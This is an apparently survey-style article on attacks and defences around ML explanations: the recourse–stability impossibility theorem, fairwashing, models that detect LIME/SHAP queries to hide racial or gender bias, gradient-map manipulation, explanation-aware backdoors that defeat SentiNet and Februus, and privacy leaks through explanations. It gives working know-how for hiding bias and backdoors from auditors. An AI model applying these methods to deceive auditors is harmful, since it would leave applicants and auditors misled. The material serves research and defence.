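A rejected loan applicant usually wants to know what to change. An explanation offers recourse if it names a change the applicant could make that would reverse the decision. Counterfactual explanations do this directly. An attribution map can do it too, if its positive scores mark features to raise and its negative scores mark features to lower.

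Requiring recourse protects applicants from an institution that gives explanations no one can act on, such as "you are too young". The institution can do this without tampering with anything. Requiring stability protects against a different kind of attacker, who alters the input. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that for some models no explainer can provide both recourse and stability.

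### The impossibility theorem

Fokkema and colleagues assume that an applicant with features $x$ can change them by a distance of at most $\rho$, called the applicant's reach here. Some features, such as age, may be off limits. Let $T(x)$ be the set of inputs within reach that get the decision the applicant wants. An explainer $h$ is recourse sensitive if, whenever $T(x)$ isn't empty,

$$h(x) = \alpha\,(y - x) \quad \text{for some } \alpha > 0 \text{ and some } y \in T(x)$$

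The explanation must therefore point towards an approval within reach, but not necessarily the nearest one. The explanation can be any length. If no approval is within reach, the explanation can be anything.

The other requirement is continuity, which means that the explanations of two inputs become arbitrarily similar as the inputs get closer together. Lipschitz stability for all nearby pairs implies continuity, so a model that rules out continuity also rules out this kind of stability.

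According to the theorem, for every reach $\rho > 0$ there is a model with a continuous score for which no explainer is both recourse sensitive and continuous. The theorem's conditions are mild; for example, the features must be able to vary by more than $\rho$ along some line. It also covers counterfactual explanations, because the difference between the counterfactual and the original input gives each feature a score.

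### A one-dimensional example

Fokkema and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that accepts a profile picture only if the person stands out from the background. Let $x$ be the person's brightness minus the background's, scaled so that the model accepts the picture if $x \le -1$ or $x \ge 1$.

Suppose the applicant's reach is 1.5. For a rejected picture with $x$ below −0.5, the only approvals within reach are to the left, so the score must be negative. Above 0.5, they are all to the right, so the score must be positive. In between, the score can have either sign but can't be zero, because recourse exists and a zero score doesn't indicate a direction. A continuous score can't go from negative to positive without passing through zero, so no explainer can meet both requirements.

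An explainer that always points to the nearest approved value switches direction at zero. At $x = -0.01$ it recommends a change of −0.99, and at $x = 0.01$ a change of +0.99. The definition of recourse sensitivity requires a switch but allows it anywhere between −0.5 and 0.5.

Whether this model causes a contradiction depends on the reach:

| Reach | Can an explainer meet both requirements? | Reason |
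|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 | Yes | Near zero no approval is within reach, so the score can pass through zero there |
| At least 1 but less than 2 | No | Every rejected applicant has an option, but some can only go left and others only right |
| 2 or more | Yes | Every rejected applicant can go right, so the score never has to change sign |

Fokkema and colleagues find the same range for a two-feature version in which the model rejects everything inside a circle of radius 1. To prove the theorem for any reach, they build a model like the one above and make its rejected zone wider than the reach but narrower than twice the reach. With several features, the model's score varies in only one direction, and the same argument applies along that direction.

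Standard explainers fail in this way. On a rejected picture in which the person and background were equally bright, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients gave every pixel a score of zero. A version of LIME that treated the person and the background as two patches gave both a large positive score. This suggests brightening the whole picture, which would leave the contrast unchanged.

Requiring stability only between inputs of the same class, or only for inputs with a large margin, resolved the conflict with change on flip, but neither restriction helps here. The inputs on both sides of the switch are rejected, so they have the same class. If the switch is at zero, it is also as far from the boundaries as a rejected input can be.

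Allowing small jumps helps attribution maps more than counterfactuals. Only the direction of an attribution score matters, so a score of −0.001 on one side of the switch and 0.001 on the other would satisfy recourse sensitivity, though the applicant might take either for zero. A counterfactual has to be an approved picture, so it lies at −1 or below on one side of the switch and at 1 or above on the other, which puts the two counterfactuals at least 2 apart however similar the original pictures are.

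### Does the jump help an attacker?

The theorem shows a conflict between two requirements, but it doesn't model two attackers. Fokkema and colleagues want continuity because similar people should get similar advice, and nobody in their setting manipulates an input. To read their result as a conflict between defences, we have to add an attacker who, for example, changes a picture from −0.01 to 0.01.

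That attacker reverses the advice but does little harm, because the applicant is told "make the person brighter" instead of "make the person darker", and either change would work. The only danger is that the explainer calculates the change for the nudged picture, because raising the original by 0.99 takes it only to 0.98, just short of approval.

A small safety margin fixes this. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) looks for actions that would work for both the applicant and anyone with slightly different features. In the example, raising $x$ by 1.1 works from any starting point within 0.1 of zero. This kind of robustness doesn't require continuity, since two neighbours can receive opposite recommendations as long as each recommendation would work for both. However, everyone in the neighbourhood must have some form of recourse, and the safety margin means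 the applicant has to make a larger change.

An attacker could do more harm by steering the applicant towards an option that is more expensive or difficult than the other. The theorem proves that two properties of explanations are logically incompatible, but it doesn't measure this harm, so it doesn't show that an attacker can exploit the incompatibility.

### Ways around the theorem

Fokkema and colleagues think that recourse should take priority if a system can't provide both, but they also discuss ways to avoid the choice.

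One option is to restrict the model. If the approved inputs form a convex set, meaning that the straight line between any two of them contains only approved inputs, every applicant has a unique nearest approved input. The change needed to reach it varies continuously with the applicant's own input, so the nearest counterfactual meets both requirements. Linear models meet this condition. In the example, accepting only pictures with $x \ge 1$ would be enough. But Fokkema and colleagues consider the restriction too severe for most uses, because adding a single quadratic feature can bring the problem back, and decision trees and neural networks are also likely to have the problem.

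Accepting jumps in the advice at points where the nearest approved input isn't unique is not fully satisfactory. These points have zero volume in the space of inputs, but everyone close to one has a near neighbour who receives very different advice.

An explainer could also describe the change in more abstract terms. The advice "increase the contrast" is correct on both sides of zero, so it needn't change abruptly there. The applicant then has to work out how to make the change, which is easy for a photograph but may be hard for an abstract feature of a credit model.

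The most natural solution is to give several explanations at once. If the system lists both −1 and 1 as targets for every rejected picture, the list never changes and the applicant can choose between them. If it lists only the options within reach, an entry still appears or disappears at −0.5 and 0.5, but most small changes to the picture do not affect the list. Fokkema and colleagues propose this only as a preliminary idea. The explainer must find all the relevant options, which is harder with hundreds of features than with one.

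Related methods compute whole regions of counterfactuals. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 method that finds regions where every counterfactual stays valid under small perturbations. A region such as "anything from 1 to 1.2" leaves room for the applicant to make imprecise changes, but a system that reports only one region still has to switch from one side to the other at some point.

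### Manipulated counterfactuals

Unstable recourse is more dangerous when the model's owner can exploit it. Auditors sometimes test for discrimination by measuring the distance from each rejected person to the recommended counterfactual, then comparing the averages for two groups. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained models that pass this test but secretly offer one group much closer counterfactuals.

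The attack targets explainers that start at the applicant's features and improve a candidate counterfactual step by step. Such a search can stop at an option that is better than similar options but far from the best. The dishonest owner builds the model so that searches from an applicant's unaltered features end at options requiring large changes, while adding a small, fixed perturbation to the features leads the search to an option requiring only small ones. In one illustration, changing a man's age by half a year was enough. The owner applies the perturbation only for the favoured group, and the auditor never sees it.

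One experiment predicted violent crime in US communities and treated majority-Black communities as the disadvantaged group. Under a widely used search method, the average recourse cost was 35.7 for these communities and 35.3 for the others, so the model looked fair. With the perturbation, the cost for the other communities fell by a factor of about 20, to 1.8. The model's accuracy was 80.9%, compared with 81.2% for an honestly trained one. With three other search methods, the cost fell by factors of 2.3 to 4.5. On German credit data, the reductions were typically around a factor of two.

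Stability would prevent this attack, which might seem to make the theorem a serious problem for auditors. But they need only the cost to be stable, not the direction. Let $c(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest approved input. If everyone can make the same changes, the triangle inequality gives

$$|c(x) - c(x')| \le d_X(x, x')$$

Whatever the model, a small perturbation can therefore only slightly alter the true size of the smallest change needed to reverse the decision. In the picture example, the recommended direction reverses at zero, but the size of the change needed is 0.99 on both sides. So an explanation can provide recourse and keep this size stable, even where it can't provide recourse and be continuous.

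The manipulation worked because the search didn't find the smallest change that would reverse the decision. Slack and colleagues measured the favoured group's smaller changes from the original, unperturbed features, so those changes were available even without the perturbation. An explainer guaranteed to find the nearest counterfactual would have exposed the unfairness, though providing that guarantee can take a lot of computation for a large neural network.

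Adding random noise to the search's starting point is a defence that sacrifices less. It cut the owner's advantage on the crime data from a factor of 20 to 1.2. The manipulated model's accuracy also dropped to 75.3%, but an honest owner's model wouldn't lose accuracy, since the starting point doesn't affect how well a model predicts. Using a smaller model also weakened the attack, but with a quarter of the parameters, accuracy fell from about 80% to 72%.

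### Robust predictions make recourse more expensive

Defences against ordinary adversarial examples conflict with recourse more directly. If a defence guarantees a margin greater than $r$ around a rejected applicant, no change of size $r$ or less can turn the rejection into an approval. An applicant who can make only changes of that size therefore has no recourse.

Krishna, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *On the Trade-offs between Adversarial Robustness and Actionable Explanations*, measured the effect of adversarial training on recourse using three datasets about credit, income and bail. They trained logistic regression models and small neural networks against perturbations of up to 0.3, and compared them with ordinary models. Recourse always required larger changes under the adversarially trained models, and the changes tended to grow with the training radius. The searches for recourse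 also failed more often, and on average the share of recommendations that produced the desired decision fell to zero for models trained with a radius above 0.2.

The applicants may still have had recourse despite that zero, because Krishna and colleagues limited the resources available to each search, and a longer search might have found more distant options. Their theorems on cost limit how much the costs for the two kinds of model can differ but don't establish which is higher, so the evidence for an increase comes from the experiments.

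How much more applicants must change to be approved depends on how the developer trains the model. Hardy, Yetukuri and Liu (2023), in *Adaptive Adversarial Training Does Not Increase Recourse Costs*, argued that a single radius is inappropriate because some people are closer to approval than others. They tested two methods that adjust the protection for each training example. On three datasets, one of these methods, max-margin adversarial training, required hardly more change from applicants than ordinary training did and still made the labels more robust. But models trained with a fixed radius were substantially more robust to attacks within that radius. The adaptive methods therefore reduce the conflict partly by giving up some protection. This turns the conflict into a shared cost when the applicant's reach is larger than the required margin.

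Recourse that requires a smaller change isn't always better, either. Hardy and colleagues point out that a tiny change that gets a loan approved without making the borrower more likely to repay is an adversarial example, and acting on it could hurt both the borrower and the lender. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) notes that adversarial training can remove such implausible explanations. The average size of the required change therefore can't show on its own how much useful recourse a defence has removed.

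### Advice that survives a new model

Applicants also need protection from the institution's own model updates. Someone may spend a year following a recommendation, but if the lender has retrained its model in the meantime, it may reject the improved application. Research on "robust" counterfactuals often addresses this problem rather than small changes to the input.

The usual remedy is to recommend a point further inside the approved region. *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski, 2026) makes the degree of caution adjustable through a single setting, which determines what share of a collection of plausible models should approve the counterfactual.

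How well such advice lasts depends heavily on how the institution changes its model. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (Kostrzewa and Zięba, 2026) tested six robust methods and two ordinary ones on four datasets, applying the same eight kinds of change to each. On breast cancer data, 94% of the counterfactuals from a method called APΔS survived small random changes to the model's parameters, but only 11% survived retraining from a different random starting point and 16% survived a change of network architecture. The method's guarantee covers only small parameter changes, which altered 0.95% of the models' predictions on average, compared with 4.6% for retraining from a new starting point.

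A method called RobX did much better, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals surviving in every test. It moves a candidate towards a real training example around which the model's prediction is steady, so its counterfactuals may also reveal something about the training data. Its stricter setting always produced the most distant counterfactuals of any method, and APΔS always produced the closest. On home-equity loan data, the stricter setting raised RobX's average distance from 0.96 to 1.37 without noticeably improving survival.

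## When the model's owner or supplier is the attacker

The owner who secretly offered one group easier recourse did so by training the model to mislead the explainer. Adversarial training and the other defences applied during training can't stop such an owner, because the owner would have to apply them. An auditor who distrusts the model's builder needs explanations that are hard for the builder to fake.

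A dishonest owner runs the system and wants auditors and customers to believe its decisions are fair. A tampering supplier sells or publishes a model with a hidden behaviour and wants the buyer to use it without noticing that behaviour.

### Fair-looking stand-ins for unfair models

Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, define fairwashing as promoting the false perception that a model respects ethical values. They consider an owner who keeps the real model secret and shows the auditor a surrogate, a simpler model that people can read and that mostly makes the same decisions. Their program, LaundryML, searches for surrogates in the form of rule lists, in which the first if-then rule that applies determines the decision. It minimises

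$$(1-\beta)\cdot\text{disagreement} + \beta\cdot\text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

Disagreement is the share of cases in which the surrogate and the real model differ, unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable decisions, and $K$ is the number of rules. The program produces many lists, and the owner can pick the most convincing one. On US census data with a gender bias and Florida criminal records with a racial bias, the program found lists that closely matched the real model but were considerably less unfair than it.

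Close agreement between a surrogate and a model is weak evidence that the model is as fair as the surrogate. Suppose a bank's model approves 300 of 500 men and 200 of 500 women, a gap of 20 percentage points. A surrogate that approves the same people and 100 more women has no gap, yet it agrees with the model on 900 of the 1,000 applicants.

Testing the surrogate on new applicants may not reveal the deception either. In *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (2021), Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues found that such surrogates can rationalise later decisions about people outside the group for which the owner built them. They propose measuring the risk by how widely unfairness varies among all surrogates that agree closely with the model. If the range includes both fair and very unfair surrogates, a fair one is weak evidence that the model is fair. An auditor who can see the real decisions would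 learn more by comparing the two groups' approval rates.

### Hiding bias from LIME and SHAP

LIME and SHAP query the real model, so the owner can't simply substitute a surrogate. But most of their queries are artificial inputs, which often look unlike real people. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed how an owner can exploit this with a model that behaves differently on the two kinds of input:

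$$e(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like real data} \\ \psi(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the biased model and $\psi$ is a harmless one. An ordinary classifier, trained to tell real records from altered ones, determines which model's output is returned.

In the tests, $f$ based every decision on race or gender alone. On two datasets, $\psi$ used one or two invented features unrelated to race, and on the third it used the size of loan payments relative to income. The table shows how often the attack kept the sensitive feature from ranking first in the explanation. The last column shows how often the model built to fool SHAP made the same decision as $f$ on real records.

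| Dataset | Sensitive feature | LIME, one harmless feature | SHAP, one harmless feature | SHAP, two harmless features | Same decision as $f$ (SHAP attack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (reoffending) | Race | 100% | 84% | 67% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime | Racial makeup | 100% | 100% | 71% | 75% |
| German credit | Gender | 91% | 85% | – | 80% |

The owner could hide the discrimination from LIME without giving up any of it, since the model's decisions on real records always matched those of $f$. SHAP was harder to fool. Slack and colleagues attribute this partly to completeness, which tends to spread relevance over several features when no single one stands out. Hiding from SHAP also meant giving up some of the discrimination, because the model's decisions differed from those of $f$ on 9% to 25% of real records.

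Changing the width of LIME's neighbourhood didn't weaken the attack. Switching explainers worked better, because models built to fool LIME didn't fool SHAP. The attack depends on telling real inputs from artificial ones, so more realistic artificial inputs should make it harder. Baniecki and Biecek list more focused sampling among the proposed defences.

These models were so biased that comparing their decisions by race or gender would have exposed them at once. The experiment therefore shows that an explanation can fail to reveal even blatant discrimination, but it does not show that the owner could have passed a competent audit.

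On COMPAS, LIME ranked the same invented feature first for every person tested. An auditor who tested for stability by checking whether similar people received similar explanations would therefore have found nothing wrong.

### Manipulating gradients away from the data

Gradient-based explainers don't need artificial inputs far from the original, but they have a related weakness. Real data usually vary in far fewer ways than the input format allows. For example, most combinations of pixel values look like noise. Training determines how the model's score changes between realistic inputs but hardly constrains how it changes in other directions. The gradient includes those directions too.

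Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, turned this into a theorem. Suppose inputs have $D$ features but real data lie on a smooth surface with only $d$ dimensions. Under mild conditions, for any model and any target map $m$, there is another model that gives exactly the same outputs on real data and whose gradient map $\tilde h$ satisfies

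$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\big(\tilde h_i(x) - m_i(x)\big)^2 \le \frac{d}{D}$$

after rescaling the relevance scores to a range of 1. If $d$ is much smaller than $D$, the owner controls almost the whole map, and no accuracy test on real data can detect the change.

Their example is a bank that scores applicants by $0.9\,x_\text{gender} + 0.1\,x_\text{income}$, where gender is 1 for men and −1 for women. The gradient map is (0.9, 0.1), which exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds taxes paid as a third feature. Everyone pays 40% of their income in tax, so $0.4\,x_\text{income} - x_\text{taxes}$ is always zero and the bank can add 1,000 times this amount without changing any decision:

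$$0.9\,x_\text{gender} + 400.1\,x_\text{income} - 1000\,x_\text{taxes}$$

Gender now accounts for less than 0.1% of the total relevance in the gradient map, down from 90%.

Completeness doesn't prevent this. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference would give an applicant with income $i$ a relevance of $400.1i$ for income and $-400i$ for taxes. These sum to the correct $0.1i$, but the magnitude of each is much larger than that of gender's relevance unless the income is close to zero.

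The method also works on neural networks. Anders and colleagues retrained image classifiers so that their explanation maps showed the number 42. Accuracy changed by about 0.2%, and the structural similarity between the maps and the target was around 0.8 out of 1. A single manipulated model produced misleading maps for gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and Integrated Gradients.

Anders and colleagues defend against this by projecting the map onto the directions in which real data vary. In the bank example, this removes whatever the bank added along the direction (0, 0.4, −1). The maps of the honest and manipulated models both become roughly (0.90, 0.09, 0.03), and gender again ranks first. When Anders and colleagues trained models specifically to manipulate projected maps, they had much less success than with ordinary maps.

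The hard part is finding the right directions. The nearest training examples were enough for simple greyscale images, but CIFAR-10 required training another neural network, which took about 48 hours on four graphics cards. The auditor also needs real data that the owner hasn't doctored.

But projection can make an outsider's attack harder to see. In the manipulated bank model, an applicant who understates taxes by 0.002 gains 2 points, more than the 1.8 points that separate a man from a woman with the same income. The original map shows this extreme sensitivity to taxes, which a dishonest applicant could use to flip the decision. The projected map still points to gender, which better describes how the model treats honest applicants. This is a toy example, and Anders and colleagues didn't test projected maps against altered inputs.

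Showing both maps would avoid the choice. But a large difference between them wouldn't prove manipulation, because honest training also leaves the other directions largely to chance.

### Can explanations work between opponents?

An owner may gain an advantage just by choosing which explanation to give, without manipulating anything. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes cooperative uses of explanations, such as debugging a model, from adversarial ones, such as justifying a rejected loan. In a cooperative setting, everyone wants the most informative explanation, but a bank that expects an applicant to challenge its decision has a reason to give the explanation that is hardest to contest.

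The bank can do this because a complicated model usually has no single true reason for a decision. Bordt and colleagues say the bank can choose the explainer, its settings, the reference data, and the exact shape of the boundary between approval and rejection. They ran four explainers on a 12-feature model's income prediction for one person. A version of SHAP gave the first feature a large share of the relevance, while a method based on counterfactuals ranked the ninth feature highest. Each result follows from a defensible method, so an applicant would struggle to show that the bank had chosen in bad faith.

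They argue that testing the explanations doesn't solve the problem. An examiner can at best check that an explanation is consistent with the model's decisions, and someone with enough access to do that would usually learn more by testing the decisions directly. They conclude that if society doesn't want to give the owner this discretion, it should forbid black-box models for the purpose and require interpretable ones. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) likewise argues for building inspectable reasoning into a system from the start.

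One reply is that many uses of post-hoc explanations aren't adversarial. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) defends them in a field that Bordt and colleagues consider cooperative to a degree. This reply limits the scope of their argument but doesn't answer it for loans.

A regulator could respond more directly by prescribing the explainer, its settings and the reference data, so that the bank couldn't choose a convenient explanation. But the bank would still control the decision boundary, which is what the attacks on LIME, SHAP and gradients exploit. The ambiguity argument is therefore strongest against treating an explanation as proof of fairness. An explanation that points to race or gender can still give an auditor a useful lead.

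### Backdoors that also control the explanation

A malicious supplier usually wants the model to appear normal until a chosen moment. An ordinary backdoor makes the model predict the attacker's class whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small square in the corner of an image. Heat maps tend to highlight the trigger because it decides the prediction. Noppel built explanation-aware backdoors, which also control the heat map. The Android malware attack described earlier was one. An explanation-preserving version leaves the map as it would have been without the trigger.

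Noppel tested this version on CIFAR-10 against two defences that rely on GradCAM to find triggers. SentiNet cuts out the highlighted region, pastes it onto clean images and checks whether the region changes their labels too. Februus removes the highlighted region from every image, fills the gap with generated content and then classifies the image. The table gives the range over several settings.

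| Measure | Ordinary backdoor | Explanation-preserving backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap between the trigger and SentiNet's cut-out | 0.62–0.74 | 0–0.01 |
| SentiNet's accuracy at recognising triggered images (50% is guessing) | 99–100% | 56–65% |
| Attack success after Februus | 6% | 99.9–100% |

Both defences failed because they looked for the trigger in the wrong place. Februus also reduced accuracy on clean images by about 7 percentage points, so the buyer would have lost accuracy without gaining protection. Testing the backdoored models on clean images would not have revealed the problem, since they classified about 91% to 92% of them correctly, close to the original model's accuracy.

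A backdoor built for one explainer often failed to fool another, especially when the two worked differently. But Noppel also trained single models that fooled three explainers at once, so checking a model with a different explainer helps only if the supplier didn't anticipate that explainer.

Defences that help against outsiders did little against these attackers. SmoothGrad slightly weakened a backdoor built for plain gradient maps, but the attack became fully effective again when Noppel included SmoothGrad in its training. Adding random noise to the inputs was worse, because accuracy on clean images began to fall at a tenth of the noise level needed to disrupt the trigger.

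### Steady under small input changes, sensitive to the model

Stability protects an explanation against outsiders who alter the input. Against an owner or supplier, the explanation should change when the model does. Writing $h_f(x)$ for the explanation of model $f$ on input $x$, this requirement is

$$d(h_f(x), h_{f'}(x)) > \tau \quad \text{for relevantly different models } f, f'$$

This requirement concerns the explanations of two models on the same input. It is logically compatible with stability, which concerns one model's explanations of different inputs. For example, a linear model's signed gradient map consists of the model's weights, so it is the same for every input and changes whenever the weights do.

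An auditor needs an explainer whose map changes when, and only when, the model uses features differently on real inputs. In the bank example, the map changed completely although the model treated every real applicant as before. An explainer that reacts to any change in the model therefore lets a dishonest owner control the map.

Randomisation tests check a minimal form of this requirement. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues introduced these tests, which replace some or all of a network's learned weights with random ones. This drastically changes the network's output, so an explanation that stays the same can't be describing what the network had learned. Baniecki and Biecek point out that the tests also showed that judging explanations by eye is dangerous, because it can favour methods that merely look convincing. For instance, a map that traced the outlines of objects would look sensible and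 remain stable under small changes to the image, but it would be identical for a trained network and a random one.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists failing such checks among the known problems of attribution methods. But passing the checks is weak evidence of safety, because Anders and colleagues were able to manipulate gradient maps by exploiting the maps' strong sensitivity to the model's weights.

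Heavy smoothing can make an explanation more stable but less sensitive to the model. Averaging gradient maps over random noise, as SmoothGrad does, gives the gradient of a blurred version of the model's score. If two models differ only in details finer than the noise, their smoothed maps are almost identical. More noise hides larger differences, until the map carries little information about either the input or the model. SmoothGrad's noisy copies of the input are also artificial, and a dishonest owner could try to recognise them as with LIME's artificial inputs.

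Adversarial training may have a similar effect. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) reports that it often makes image features easier for people to interpret but can reduce the fidelity of explanations for other kinds of data. This matters for fairwashing, which mostly concerns tables of personal data.

Like change on flip, exposing a trigger can be logically incompatible with stability, because both requirements concern changes to the input. If stability requires images that differ in at most 16 pixels to have maps within $\varepsilon$ of each other, whatever their labels, then adding a 4-by-4-pixel trigger can't change the map by more than $\varepsilon$, even if highlighting the trigger requires a larger change. Limiting stability to pairs of images in the same class again removes the conflict. Measuring the distance between images by the largest change to any one pixel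 also removes it, if the trigger changes some pixel by more than the limit within which stability applies.

The measure used to compare maps also matters. Suppose a trigger covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image. Raising its relevance from 0 to 1 and leaving the rest of the map unchanged produces a mean squared difference of only 0.016, so a defence that keeps this difference below 0.02 would still allow the trigger to stand out. But blurring the finished map could hide it. In Noppel's experiments, GradCAM's grid had 8 by 8 cells, so a trigger of this size is about as large as one cell. Spreading that cell's relevance evenly over three by three cells would cut its peak to a ninth.

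### Proofs of a correctly computed explanation

An owner can also cheat without changing the model, by explaining decisions with a different model or running the explainer dishonestly. Cryptography can rule this out. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents its system as a response to Bordt and colleagues. The bank first publishes a commitment, a short string that binds it to one set of model weights without revealing them. With every decision, the bank supplies a LIME explanation and a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the customer verify the calculation without learning the weights.

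A valid proof shows that the bank ran the agreed version of LIME correctly on the committed model. The bank and the customer each contribute a random number, and the two numbers together determine LIME's artificial inputs, so the bank can't keep drawing samples until it gets a convenient explanation. These measures rule out fair-looking surrogates and secret model swaps. They also remove most of the discretion that worried Bordt and colleagues, but a bank that publicly fixes its choice of explainer can no longer hide it from outside attackers.

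The customer doesn't have to collect and compare many explanations, a task Yadav and colleagues consider unrealistic for an individual. With standard LIME and small neural networks, creating a proof took at most about 1.5 minutes and checking it took about 0.12 seconds. The BorderLIME variant took almost 5 minutes per proof. It first finds a nearby input with the opposite decision and explains the model there, which is more informative for applicants far from the decision boundary.

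These networks had only two hidden layers of 16 units each, and LIME used 300 artificial inputs. The proof has to cover the model's prediction on every one of those inputs, so proofs for a large model would need far more computation. Converting the weights to a format the proof system can handle lowered accuracy by about 1%.

The more fundamental limit is that a correct calculation can still give a misleading explanation. Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a biased model to produce innocuous explanations and then commit to that model. The two-part model that fooled LIME would pass, because it is a single fixed program and LIME's misleading output is the correct result of running LIME on it. A backdoored model would pass for the same reason.

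Yadav and colleagues suggest adding a cryptographic proof of how the bank trained the model, which could show that the weights came from a particular dataset and training procedure. Someone would still have to inspect the procedure, since a dishonest bank could prove that it had followed one designed to hide the bias.

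## Attackers who read explanations to extract data or copy the model

An auditor who distrusts a model's owner wants exact explanations that others can reproduce. Exact explanations also help an attacker who learns secrets from them without tampering with anything.

These attackers have three main aims. Membership inference is working out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, which is private information if, for example, all the records came from patients with one disease. Attribute inference is using the explanation of a person's case to recover a hidden fact about them, such as their race. Model extraction is building a copy of the model that makes nearly the same decisions.

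### What gradients and counterfactuals give away

With two classes, a label carries at most one bit of information, while a gradient map contains a number for every feature. The honest bank model from the previous section has the gradient map (0.9, 0.1), so one request reveals its weights for gender and income. The nearest counterfactual is almost as useful for copying a linear model, because the shortest line from an input to the boundary meets the boundary at a right angle. A single counterfactual therefore shows where the whole boundary lies.

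*SoK: Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviews 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In one, by Milli and colleagues, a copy of a digit classifier reached 95% accuracy after 10 requests for gradients, whereas reaching it with labels took 1,000 requests. In another study, which used census data, a copy trained with counterfactuals agreed with the original model in about 93% of cases after 1,000 requests.

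Counterfactuals can also show whether a record was in the training data. Models tend to make more confident predictions on records they were trained on, so these records often lie further from the decision boundary. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explanations Leak* that a counterfactual reveals this distance. On recordings of brain activity, counterfactuals raised their attack's accuracy from 58% to 77%. But Oksuz and colleagues describe an earlier attack based on the same distance that worked on one set of loan data but did little better than chance in several other tests.

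The risk of attribute inference depends heavily on the explainer. The bank's gradient map is the same for every applicant, so it reveals the model's weights but nothing about the person. Integrated Gradients with an all-zero reference multiplies each weight by the applicant's own value. A woman (coded as −1) with an income of 3 gets the map (−0.9, 0.3), and anyone who knows the weights can work out her gender and income. An attacker can learn the weights by requesting an explanation for a case with known features. Removing the sensitive feature from the model may not prevent the inference, because other features can act as proxies for it.

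### How the attacker gets the explanation

Oksuz and colleagues argue that "black-box" is too vague a description of an attack, because a system can hide its weights and still return exact gradients. They distinguish five ways of getting an explanation, each needing different controls.

| Source of the explanation | What the defender has to control |
|---|---|
| The system returns it for the attacker's own query | How much detail it contains and how many requests each person can make |
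| The attacker computes it from the system's predictions or from a copy of the model | The predictions too, since switching off explanations doesn't help |
| Somebody else's explanation leaks or that person shares it | Storage, access and how long the owner keeps reports |
| The attacker has privileged access to training or debugging tools | Who can use those tools |
| The owner publishes a simple stand-in for the whole model | What the stand-in reveals, before publication |

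Protecting customers from leaked reports conflicts directly with auditing, because an owner who deletes old explanations also deletes evidence that an auditor might need to re-examine old decisions.

### Protecting only the predictions

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Please Tell Me More*, built a membership attack that masks the pixels a map ranks highest, a few more at a time, and records how quickly the model's confidence falls. Confidence tends to fall faster for training images. The attacker learns to recognise the difference on a separate model whose training images the attacker knows.

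Liu and colleagues tested this attack against MemGuard, a defence that distorts the model's confidence scores to mislead membership attacks. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the attack's AUC fell only from about 0.94 to between 0.872 and 0.885. AUC is the probability that the attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing would score 0.5. They explain that MemGuard leaves the attribution maps unprotected. Sharma, Fok and Thing (2026) also found in *TIER* that MemGuard made almost no difference to this kind of attack.

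However, the attack was already strong without explanations. It reached an AUC of 0.935 on the undefended model when Liu and colleagues masked patches of similar pixels instead of following a map. Maps made more difference to confident identifications. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the attack found 4.3% to 5.0% of members with maps from six explainers and 3.9% without a map. The MemGuard test shows that this defence of predictions is inadequate, but because it didn't include the version without maps, we can't tell how much of the remaining leakage comes from the explanations.

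### Differential privacy and noise

Differential privacy limits what any attacker can learn about one training record. Let $D$ and $D'$ be datasets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the randomised procedure that produces the output. For every set $S$ of possible outputs, the basic version requires

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\eta}\,\Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

In differential privacy, a smaller privacy budget $\eta$ gives stronger protection. Developers usually achieve a slightly looser version of this guarantee by limiting each example's influence on training and adding noise to the updates. An explanation computed only from a model trained this way has the same guarantee.

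Some explainers also use their own real records, for instance to fit a simple model around the input. *Model Explanations with Differential Privacy* (Patel, Shokri and Zick, 2020) protects this "explanation data" separately. Its algorithm looks for the smallest privacy budget that still gives an accurate explanation, and reuses earlier private explanations so that it uses less of the budget.

Private training can severely harm both a model's accuracy and its explanations. Liu and colleagues used a privacy budget of 200,000, which is far too large to give a meaningful guarantee. The noise still reduced the attack to near guessing, but the model's accuracy fell by 11 percentage points. Its GradCAM maps were less informative than the output of an edge detector that ignores the model, so an auditor could learn little from them.

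In *Towards integration of Privacy Enhancing Technologies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Allana, Dara and colleagues (2025) tested defences against attribute inference on census, credit, criminal justice and hospital data. They added noise to the relevance scores, trained models with differential privacy, or replaced the training data with synthetic records. In the best case, the defence reduced the risk by 49% without harming accuracy or the quality of the explanations.

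Their privately trained models are weak evidence for that defence, because the models learned so little that their explanations may have had little to leak. On the census data, accuracy fell from 84.6% to at most 76.1%, and always giving the most common answer would score about 76%. On the hospital data, where the two answers are equally common, accuracy fell to about 50%.

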